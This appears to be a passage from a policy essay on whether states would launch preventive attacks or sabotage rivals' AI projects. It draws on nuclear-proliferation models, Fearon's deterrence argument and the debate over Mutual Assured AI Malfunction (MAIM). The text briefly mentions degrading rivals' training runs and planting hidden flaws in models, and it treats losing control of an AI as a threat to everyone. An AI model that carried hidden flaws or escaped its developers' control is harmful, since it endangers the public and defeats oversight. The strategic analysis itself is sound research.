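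The same reasoning shows why the leader would hide its progress. A trailing state that could see everything would attack just before the project succeeded, but if it can see nothing, it has to consider success possible in any of many years, and the danger in any one year may never look great enough to justify a war. The leader's claims that progress is slow do not help the trailing state, because the leader would make them whether or not they were true.

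### How suspicion grows

Bas and Coe gave the project two stages in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In each round the builder has a chance *e* of completing the first stage or, if it has already done so, a chance λ of completing the second and getting the weapon. The watcher has a chance σ of learning which stage the project is in. If it learns that the project is in the second stage, it attacks. If it learns that the project is still in the first, it can relax and start counting again. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows. After *i* rounds without news, the odds that the project has reached the second stage are

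*e* × (*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁱ), where *r* = (1 − λ) / (1 − *e*).

The table gives the watcher's estimate of the chance that the project is in its second stage, for two kinds of project.

| Rounds without news | *e* = 20%, λ = 20% | *e* = 10%, λ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 38% | 16% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 67% | 24% |
| Limit | 100% | 26% |

In the first project, a watching state that waits long enough becomes almost certain that its rival is in the final stage. In the second, the final stage is quick, so a rival that had reached it would probably have finished by now. The watching state's estimate of the chance that its rival is in the final stage levels off at 26 percent, and it may never attack without evidence. If it does become suspicious enough to attack, it may attack a project that is still in its first stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war. It becomes willing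 to attack sooner if the shift in power would be larger or a war would be less damaging.

Speeding up the final stage a little makes the builder more likely to succeed, but speeding it up a lot usually makes the watcher attack so much earlier that the builder's chance of success falls.

Bas and Coe tested the theory on past nuclear programs by comparing attacks with intelligence estimates. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes their results from a dataset of 219 cases. States attacked in about 6 percent of cases when they thought a program was less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent when they thought it was further away. They were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was less than four years away. The attack rates rest on very few events, and two of the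 best-known, Israel's bombings of Iraq's program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007, do not fit the pattern because Bas and Coe classed both programs as far from success. Reactors are easier to bomb before they contain radioactive fuel, so the last good moment to attack may come long before a project is nearly finished. An AI project could also have such a moment, before its owner has copied the model to many places.

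*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a later model, supports the view that doubt can restrain governments. It finds that earlier theories predict too many wars because they leave out how states keep revising their uncertain estimates of a coming shift in power.

### Visible data centers and hidden models

An AI project resembles the two-stage program in some ways. The first stage, buying chips and building data centers, is hard to hide. The second might be a new algorithm, or a model that has begun to speed up its own laboratory's research, and a few hundred people could keep either secret. But unlike a new reactor in a country with no need for electricity, a new data center is not suspicious, because companies would build it anyway to sell ordinary AI services. Satellite images, however sharp, would therefore help the trailing state detect a bid for dominance much less than spies inside a laboratory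 would.

The trailing state can also learn about the leader's progress from public releases. Each new commercial model shows roughly what its maker could do some months earlier, and a modest one is reassuring. If a leading laboratory stopped releasing models, its rivals would have reason to suspect it was hiding something, even if it had only run into technical trouble.

The nuclear model also assumes that everyone learns of a success at once, so silence can be reassuring when the final stage is quick. But a leader with a decisive AI system need not announce it. Bas and Coe note that even the Soviet Union delayed its first nuclear test until it had material for more bombs, because it knew it would be vulnerable just after revealing the first. If success can stay secret, a long silence could mean the race is already over, and a nervous government may attack on weaker evidence than it would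 need in the nuclear case.

### When more knowledge makes things worse

In Debs and Monteiro's game, better detection prevents war because the leader has not started yet and can still be deterred. In the 2016 model, the builder always continues because the watcher offers it nothing for stopping, so better monitoring mostly leads the watcher to catch and attack more projects in their final stage. If the watcher attacks only on proof, the builder's chance of finishing first is λ / (λ + σ − λσ). With λ at 30 percent, raising σ from 20 to 60 percent lowers that chance from 68 to 42 percent and raises the chance of war from 32 to 58 percent, although the watcher never attacks by mistake.

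The result reverses if the watcher attacks after a single round without news. Better monitoring then mainly brings reassuring reports, which give the builder more time. With *e* at 10 percent and the other numbers unchanged, the builder's chance of success rises from 3.7 to 6.5 percent. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* warns that measures to delay a program can help it succeed, since they may make the watcher willing to wait longer.

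The two states might instead make a deal. Bas and Coe later found that a deal is most likely when a nuclear program is rudimentary or when the watcher believes it is close to success, and less likely in between. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. The watcher backs a late deal with the threat of immediate conflict, but still has to offer more generous terms. A builder that expects those terms will turn down an early deal. An AI leader could likewise refuse limits now because it expects better terms once its rival is frightened.

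Knowing a rival's position can also affect how carefully each state builds. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled two states that divide their effort between safety and speed. A state's performance is its research capability minus its investment in safety. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of half a unit gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and more than 99 percent when *m* is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

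When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less and build more safely if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, but more dangerous when the race is highly decisive, because even the smallest advantage is then worth a great deal. Not knowing a rival's capability also carries risks. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

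The danger in this model is an accident, and neither state can attack the other. A trailing state that discovers it is hopelessly behind eases off and lets the leader win, since it still gets some benefit if the leader's technology works safely. Outside the model, a trailing state that expects the leader to dominate it may attack instead.

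## Whether nuclear weapons remove the motive to attack

A trailing state has less reason to attack if it will still be able to destroy the leader's cities after the leader has won the race. Whether advanced AI would remove that ability affects two terms of the attack condition, the chance *u* that the leader comes to dominate and the loss *L* if it does. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that if nuclear deterrence lasts, even a state far ahead in AI will have limited power to impose its preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. If deterrence fails, the leader could threaten and dominate them as no state can today.

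### Fearon's case that deterrence will last

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation (*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small, poor country needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not even been able to make the Kim government give up its weapons program. By the same reasoning,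 a leading state that AGI had made enormously rich could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

The leader could still make threats. Fearon compared great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count. He compared nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually would when its survival was in question. This reduces *L* as well as *u*, because the leader could get its way only on matters its rival cared less about.

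To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, that chance rises to 90 percent. The attacker would have little basis for knowing whether its chance per weapon was 99 or 99.9 percent, because nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale.

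The rival can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys and decide its forces' movements by private coin tosses, so that no intelligence can predict them without learning the results. Fearon drew on Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer. Better algorithms might weaken that argument, but they cannot supply information that no sensor has collected. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could reduce the danger of such an attack by disconnecting its nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks.

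Fearon thought a nearly perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could hide them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

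Fearon admitted that he had no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of generals or heads of state. But he thought that governments cannot plan sensibly if they assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once. Even racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust their own leaders with such power. Assuming AGI's powers are more limited, he concluded that the prospect of a rival getting it first justifies neither a headlong race nor a preventive attack.

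Fearon's conclusion does not rule out serious losses short of conquest. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He was also unsure whether one side might gain the ability to shut down the other's military networks while protecting its own. He was more worried that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological weapons, which would endanger both the United States and China.

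### Could AI defeat the countermeasures?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, assumes the opposite of what Fearon argued: that the first state to build an AGI it controls will dominate its rivals absolutely and face no credible threat of retaliation. For comparison, the paper gives the condition for a first strike in an ordinary nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* the value of doing so, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *C* the cost of striking. The state strikes if

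*V* > [*C* + (1 − π) × *D*] / π.

If *C* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, more than 12 when the chance is 90 percent, and only about 2 when it is 99 percent. Near certainty, a small gain in confidence greatly lowers the value victory must have. Fearon's point about testing matters because a government that cannot tell 90 percent from 99 does not know whether the strike is worth making.

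*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), the most detailed reply to Fearon's position, argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which would reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against nuclear use. Meanwhile, the trailing state would still be paying the old prices for new silos and submarines.

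A first strike could miss some missiles and still succeed if defenses stopped the ones that survived. In the example with 100 weapons and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, a defense that stops nine out of ten survivors raises the chance that no weapon gets through from 37 to 90 percent. This assumes that each weapon carries a single warhead. If one submarine survived and fired 100 warheads, the same defense would have less than one chance in 10,000 of stopping them all.

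Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving might not be enough. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut in the interceptor's cost would only make the two equal. He illustrates a reversed advantage with a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and overheads make up between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because parts are often expensive for reasons other than materials. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

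Missile defense would also need a very large number of interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 20,000 interceptors could stop about a dozen such missiles launched together from one place. That might be enough against what survived a very successful first strike, but not against an intact arsenal such as China's, which the essay puts at about 600 warheads.

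The trailing state's countermeasures also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest modifications to American warheads typically take a decade, so a rival that used AI to speed up its science might find new weaknesses faster than the United States could repair them. The paper recommends preparing many different means of retaliation and expects AI to help find more. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state has enough AI of its own to improve its forces. On this view, China would probably keep its deterrent even if the United States reached AGI first. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so its rivals might outgrow it until it collapsed politically. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to dominate. The value of *u*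 therefore depends on which state is trailing, and it may be fairly low for the United States and China, the pair in most of the models.

The leader might also avoid a decisive confrontation by making a series of demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Between demands, it could use its wealth, propaganda and deniable sabotage to weaken its rival. In Fearon's auction, the trailing state has some protection, but only when it is willing to raise the risk of war over the current demand. The leader would have trouble knowing when to stop, since even a minor provocation might make the rival's government escalate.

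Satellites and interceptors are much harder to hide than a new algorithm, and even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate was that its Golden Dome missile defense would take three years to build. A trailing state could therefore wait for evidence that the leader was trying to disarm it, then expand its arsenal or sabotage the unfinished system. Pimpale warns that by then it would be too late to deal with the cause. Attacks on the leader's AI program would work only before the leader had trained systems capable of designing the new weapons. A trailing state therefore has good reason to wait only if it thinks it could still defend its deterrent after those systems exist.

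Rendall and colleagues objected to a different part of Fearon's case. Fearon had doubted that anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and they took him to be discounting the threat for that reason. They replied that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it shows only that *u* should not be zero and gives the trailing state no way to estimate it.

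### Acting on what leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the Kreps collection, argued that even if Fearon is right about the technology, peace would still depend on what leaders believed about it. A government might attack if it wrongly expected its rival to disarm it, but would not if it wrongly felt safe.

The trailing state's leaders could think Fearon's argument is probably right and still go to war. In the worked example, with a 60 percent chance of success, a loss of 100 from domination and a cost of 20, the state attacks if it puts *u* above one third. Suppose it puts *u* at 5 percent if Fearon is right and 90 percent if he is wrong. It will then attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is wrong.

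Chinese leaders' beliefs about superintelligence are uncertain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI closely, partly because American projects are unlikely to be secure against its spies. China would then have a fairly accurate idea of whether American superintelligence would disempower it. But the paper also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mueller raised the possibility that China would not want to attack. It could let the United States take the lead, steal the results, and try to put the technology to better use. An attack might interrupt the research it hoped to copy.

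Rendall and colleagues expected many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They pointed out that the same complacency could lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. That complacency could also disappear if the leading state's AI visibly began runaway improvement, which is when the trailing state would have the least time to think.

Even if nuclear weapons removed the motive for a preventive attack, they could also create a danger of a pre-emptive one. Rendall and colleagues warned that both sides might enter a war expecting to win, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and secret cyberattacks could leave a government unaware that its forces no longer worked. A state that wrongly feared a first strike could fire early in a crisis. A weaker state might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.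 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that as AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and quicker to hit, governments will have to treat more ambiguous signs as possible attacks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, influence how much risk countries take when they bring AI into nuclear systems. Fearon, too, thought nuclear war was more likely to start from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned first strike.

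### The conditions that favor an attack

Burdette and Demelash based their analysis of preventive attack on four variables, which Import AI quotes. Each has a close counterpart in the attack condition.

| Variable | Closest term | What would encourage an attack over AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | *u* and *L* | Leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages that come quickly and last |
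| How well an attack would work | *a* | AGI depends on a few vulnerable data centers |
| What an attack would cost | *k* | The attacker expects to avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | *u* and *L* | Leaders expect the rival to attack them or make excessive demands once it is stronger |

In their account, the most important factor for AGI is the expected shift in power. They find an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state may think it has time to catch up. How well an attack would work depends on how a country builds AGI. If a project relies on enormous computing facilities, they are large targets unless the owner disperses them, hardens them and builds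 spares.

The remaining two variables limit the danger further. A state has little to gain from attacking to escape destruction if the attack starts a general war that would destroy it anyway, and a state that doesn't regard its rival as a mortal enemy may tolerate the rival's success. Leaders would have to hold several alarming beliefs at once before attacking. This fits the paper's low estimate of the chance of war, which is unchanged in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. But these beliefs tend to reinforce one another. A government that expects a sudden and permanent change in the balance of power is more likely to expect ruinous demands from the winner.

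### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller divided the measures a leader could take into three approaches. In the first, "protect and preempt", the leader reduces the attacker's chance of success, *a*, by guarding, hiding, hardening and duplicating its laboratories, power supplies and data centers, or by destroying the rival's means of attack. The leader pays for most of these defenses in advance, and they may slow its own research. They also have to cover many kinds of target, since the rival can attack the weakest. If the rival would lose almost nothing by attacking, it may try even with a small chance of success.

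Under "threaten and respond", the leader raises *k* by promising retaliation. Nuclear weapons make this a strong deterrent to a missile attack on American or Chinese soil, but nobody would readily believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run. Threatening to damage the rival's AI in return may not deter sabotage either, because a trailing state would gladly lose its weaker program if it could wreck the leader's stronger one. Retaliation also requires the leader to identify the saboteur.

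With "reassure and reward", the leader makes waiting more attractive to its rival by sharing technology, being open about its plans or even leaving its AI facilities exposed to attack. This can reduce *u*, if the leader gives up some of its advantage, or *L*, if the rival comes to expect better treatment. Mueller thought reassurance mattered most to desperate governments, citing Japan in 1941, but he expected it to be hard to achieve between the United States and China in the near term. Reassurance also conflicts with protection, since the leader cannot both shield its data centers and leave them vulnerable to show good intentions. He advised the leader not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, although companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

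In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) chose a version of protection. They wanted the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. These countermeasures would also protect the United States if it became the trailing state. If it were confident that it could survive China's lead, its own estimate of *u* would be lower and it would be less tempted to attack. However, some countermeasures might look to a rival like preparations to neutralize its nuclear deterrent, which would raise the rival's estimate of *u*.

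### The worked example with a low *u* and a high *k*

In the original example, an attack with a 60 percent chance of success reduced the trailing state's expected loss by 30 but brought a loss of 20, so the state attacked. Nuclear weapons can reverse that choice by lowering *u*, the chance that the leader comes to dominate. If the trailing state trusts its deterrent and puts *u* at 5 percent, the benefit of attacking falls to 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3, and it waits. Nuclear weapons can also reverse the choice by lowering *L*, the loss a dominant leader could impose. If *u* stays at 50 percent but *L* falls from 100 to 30, the benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9, and the trailing state again waits.

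The leader's nuclear weapons raise *k*. Suppose that an attack costs the trailing state 10 directly, that a nuclear war would cost it 1,000, and that the attack has a chance *r* of starting one. Then *k* = 10 + 1,000*r*. The original cost of 20 corresponds to a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and a risk above 2 percent would make the trailing state wait. A government that considered domination as bad as nuclear war would accept a much higher risk. If both would cost it 100, it would attack unless the risk was at least 20 percent.

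The risk would probably be high in any attack large enough to cripple the leader's AI industry by force. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Fearon's 1995 model gives a similar result. In the example with a decisive advantage, attacking was worth 6.5 to the trailing state and peace only 1, because its losses from war equaled only half of one round's prize. If those losses exceeded six rounds' prizes, peace would be better even at a value of 1.

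Sabotage has a much lower cost but is less likely to work. In the table, it has a 20 percent chance of success and a cost of 2. The assumed risk of nuclear war from a missile attack is 5 percent.

| Attack | *a* | *u* | *L* | *k* | Benefit (*a* × *u* × *L*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 50% | 100 | 20 | 30 | Attack |
| Same attack, trusted deterrent | 60% | 5% | 100 | 20 | 3 | Wait |
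| Missile attack | 60% | 50% | 100 | 60 | 30 | Wait |
| Deniable sabotage | 20% | 50% | 100 | 2 | 10 | Attack |
| Deniable sabotage, trusted deterrent | 20% | 5% | 100 | 2 | 1 | Wait |

A high *k* keeps the trailing state from launching missiles but leaves it with a reason to sabotage the leader's project. With a low *u*, it has no good reason to do either, unless sabotage costs it less than 1.

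## Threatening sabotage to keep the sides level

A trailing state that would never fire missiles at the leader's data centers may still sabotage them in secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to the paper, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, none makes the attempt, and the great powers stay roughly level.

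The rivals would climb an escalation ladder, starting with espionage to find out what the leader is building. They would then move to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse than it should. The next steps would be open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Because the escalation is gradual, the leader has several chances to stop before the two countries are at war, and the trailing state can find out whether the milder methods work.

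Governments have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets could have retaliated at the time with a nuclear attack on the saboteur's own cities.

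Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave the trailing state two reasons to act. The leader might dominate it, or the leader might lose control of an AI that then threatened everyone. Let *v* be the chance that the leader loses control and *M* the trailing state's loss if that happens. The attack condition becomes

*a* × (*u* × *L* + *v* × *M*) > *k*.

A trusted nuclear deterrent lowers *u* but does not change *v*. In the previous section's example, such a deterrent cut the benefit of deniable sabotage to 1, less than its cost of 2. If there is also a 5 percent chance of an AI disaster in which the trailing state would lose 200, the benefit rises to 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3, and sabotage is worthwhile again. This assumes that the trailing state would not run the same risk with its own project.

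### A prediction and a proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a prediction about how states behave, arguing that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even if they haven't recognized it, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers more cautiously expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as governments recognized the possibility. The paper also proposes that governments could make this standoff stable by explaining their escalation ladders to each other, discussing which projects would provoke an attack, leaving their data centers exposed, and eventually admitting inspectors.

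Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the MAIM paper blurred its prediction with its proposal. The difference matters because sabotage could become routine without persuading either side to hold back. The prediction would then be partly right, but the proposal would fail. Conversely, MAIM might work if two governments adopted it, even if none would do so unprompted.

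### Stopping the gain or punishing it

The leader again compares restraint with a race that its rival will attack. If *W* is its payoff from an unopposed race, *R* its payoff from restraint and *h* the damage from an attack, it prefers restraint when

*R* > (1 − *a*) × *W* − *h*.

A rival can make the right side smaller by raising *a*, which denies the leader its gain, or by raising *h*, which punishes it. Nuclear retaliation is almost entirely punishment, because it harms the attacker but cannot undo the first strike. Sabotage is almost entirely denial, since a corrupted training run does little harm beyond the loss of the model.

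This difference makes the threat of sabotage more believable in one respect, because sabotaging a dangerous project removes a danger to the saboteur, whereas retaliating after a nuclear strike gains a state nothing except revenge. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that denial works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But the saboteur has to succeed before the leader finishes.

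MAIM keeps the peace only if attacking is the trailing state's best reply to a race and the leader, foreseeing the attack, prefers restraint. The table uses the values from earlier examples, with *u* at 50 percent, *L* at 100, *W* at 40 and *R* at −5. The values for the open cyberattack are new and, like the others, illustrative.

| Method | *a* | *k* | Benefit to trailing state | Would it attack? | *h* | Leader's payoff from racing under attack | Would this deter the leader? |
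|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 2 | 10 | Yes | 2 | 30 | No |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 10 | 20 | Yes | 5 | 19 | No |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 60 | 30 | No | 30 | −14 | Yes |

Of the three methods, the trailing state would use only the two that do not deter the leader. In equilibrium the leader races and its rival launches cyberattacks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes something similar in tabletop exercises. Teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides, but the essay's author had not yet seen sabotage, or even missiles, halt AI development in a game.

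In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so denial might never be enough. In the table, even if the cyberattack were certain to work, the leader would get −5 from racing, the same as from restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which leaves less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if those drew milder attacks. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a fair defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it weakens the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which is supposed to prevent a nuclear attack altogether.

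A better answer to the RAND objection is that restraint need not mean giving up AI. If the rival objects only to the most dangerous projects, the leader can keep selling ordinary AI services and using them in medicine and industry. Suppose this makes restraint worth 5 instead of −5. The threat of a cyberattack then deters the leader if the attack would work more than 75 percent of the time. A single attempt has only a 40 percent chance of success, but three independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would also leave the trailing state better off than not attacking, so its threat to keep trying is credible. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the leader would repair the weakness that the first one exposed.

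The required success rate also depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* models the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose sabotage ruins a lone racer's project with probability *a*, leaving that state with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*a*. Once *a* exceeds one third, this is less than 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is low because winning is worth only a little more than parity, but the paper cautions that only the order of its payoffs matters.

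Some critics have argued that MAIM yields no Nash equilibrium (what this text calls an equilibrium) because the prize for reaching superintelligence first could be infinite. But John Nash proved that every game with finite payoffs and a limited number of moves has at least one equilibrium, though the players may have to randomize, as they do in the race under cyberattack in the table. The critics can still fairly say that a large enough prize rules out restraint. If *W* is 400 instead of 40, and restraint is still worth 5, the cyberattack must work more than 97.5 percent of the time to make restraint the better choice. If *W* is infinite, the attack must be certain to work. But a government pursuing an infinite prize would also accept any risk of nuclear war, so by the same reasoning nuclear weapons could not deter it either. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that any real state would race whatever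 the risk.

### Delaney's three premises

In his IAPS paper on deterrence, Oscar Delaney took China as the trailing state and divided the prediction into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. Delaney gave this a probability of about 70 percent. Much depends on how fast the change happens. If it takes months or years, China should have time to notice. If it is faster, China may be taken by surprise, and if it is much slower, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Nuclear deterrence makes the premise less likely, as does the difficulty of predicting what an unprecedented technology will do, however good China's spies are.

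The second premise is that China will act, which Delaney defined as delaying American AI by at least six months and considered about 60 percent likely. One reason to act is that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its main interests, and no promise it made now would bind it once it was dominant. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggested that the United States could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and a duty to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He doubted that Washington would want to accept such tight constraints. China might still hold back because it feared the American response, because it expected to steal the leader's models, or because attacking another country's civilian computing industry with missiles is so far outside normal practice. Russia might have more reason to attack than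 China, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

The third premise, also put at about 60 percent, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. World domination is not a high priority for American voters, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. The American government could save face by attributing the slowdown to its own safety concerns. However, the United States might take the attacks as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, or it might move its AI work into protected or scattered facilities. But Delaney noted that if China planted hidden flaws in American models, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not dare to use them for military purposes.

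Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's overall estimate of about 25 percent. The same figures imply probabilities for the other possibilities.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

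If China acts effectively, there is a 40 percent chance that it ends up confronting a nuclear power that refuses to yield. Delaney's definitions also leave out the outcome that would suit MAIM's supporters best, in which the United States foresees the attacks and never races. Deterrence would have worked, but the second premise would be false because China would not need to delay anything. Delaney recognized that the United States might choose this course, or might only avoid racing visibly.

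### A line that both sides can recognize

MIRI's essay, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, tests MAIM against conditions taken from the study of military deterrence. Deterrence needs a red line that a state must cross to do what its rival wants to prevent. The rival must be able to communicate the line clearly and notice when the state crosses it. The rival must also have the means and the will to respond, and the response must hurt the state more than crossing the line would benefit it. The state, in turn, must care about what it stands to gain and lose. The essay finds that the red line is MAIM's weakest point.

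Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. MIRI objected that this line comes very late, because automated research may be only a short step from a weapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. It is also hard to tell when a state has crossed the line, because AI speeds up research by degrees, and a leader could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible would not help much, because a model that is better at writing ordinary software is usually better at AI research too, and its abilities can grow after training as engineers connect it to new tools. Even its developers cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge with much less information.

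Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, but denied that deterrence needs an exact one. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" still influence behavior. Delaney made a similar point about the Russian jets and drones that approach NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. Milder attacks can also show the leading state how much its rival will tolerate. However, a laboratory may not know that its latest model has alarmed a foreign government, whereas a fighter pilot knows roughly where the border is.

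The time available matters as much as the clarity of the line. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, feared that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja said that most projections put it at months to years. A trailing state with months or years could try several kinds of sabotage and see which worked, but one with only days or weeks would have to strike hard at the first alarm or prepare to strike before the recursion began.

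A state that threatens sabotage has to be able to see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that governments will find this harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had suggested using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI's author found this circular. The state wants inspections because it cannot tell when its rival crosses a line, and for the same reason it cannot credibly threaten to attack when that happens. It could instead threaten something else, such as a harmless AI project or an asset unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

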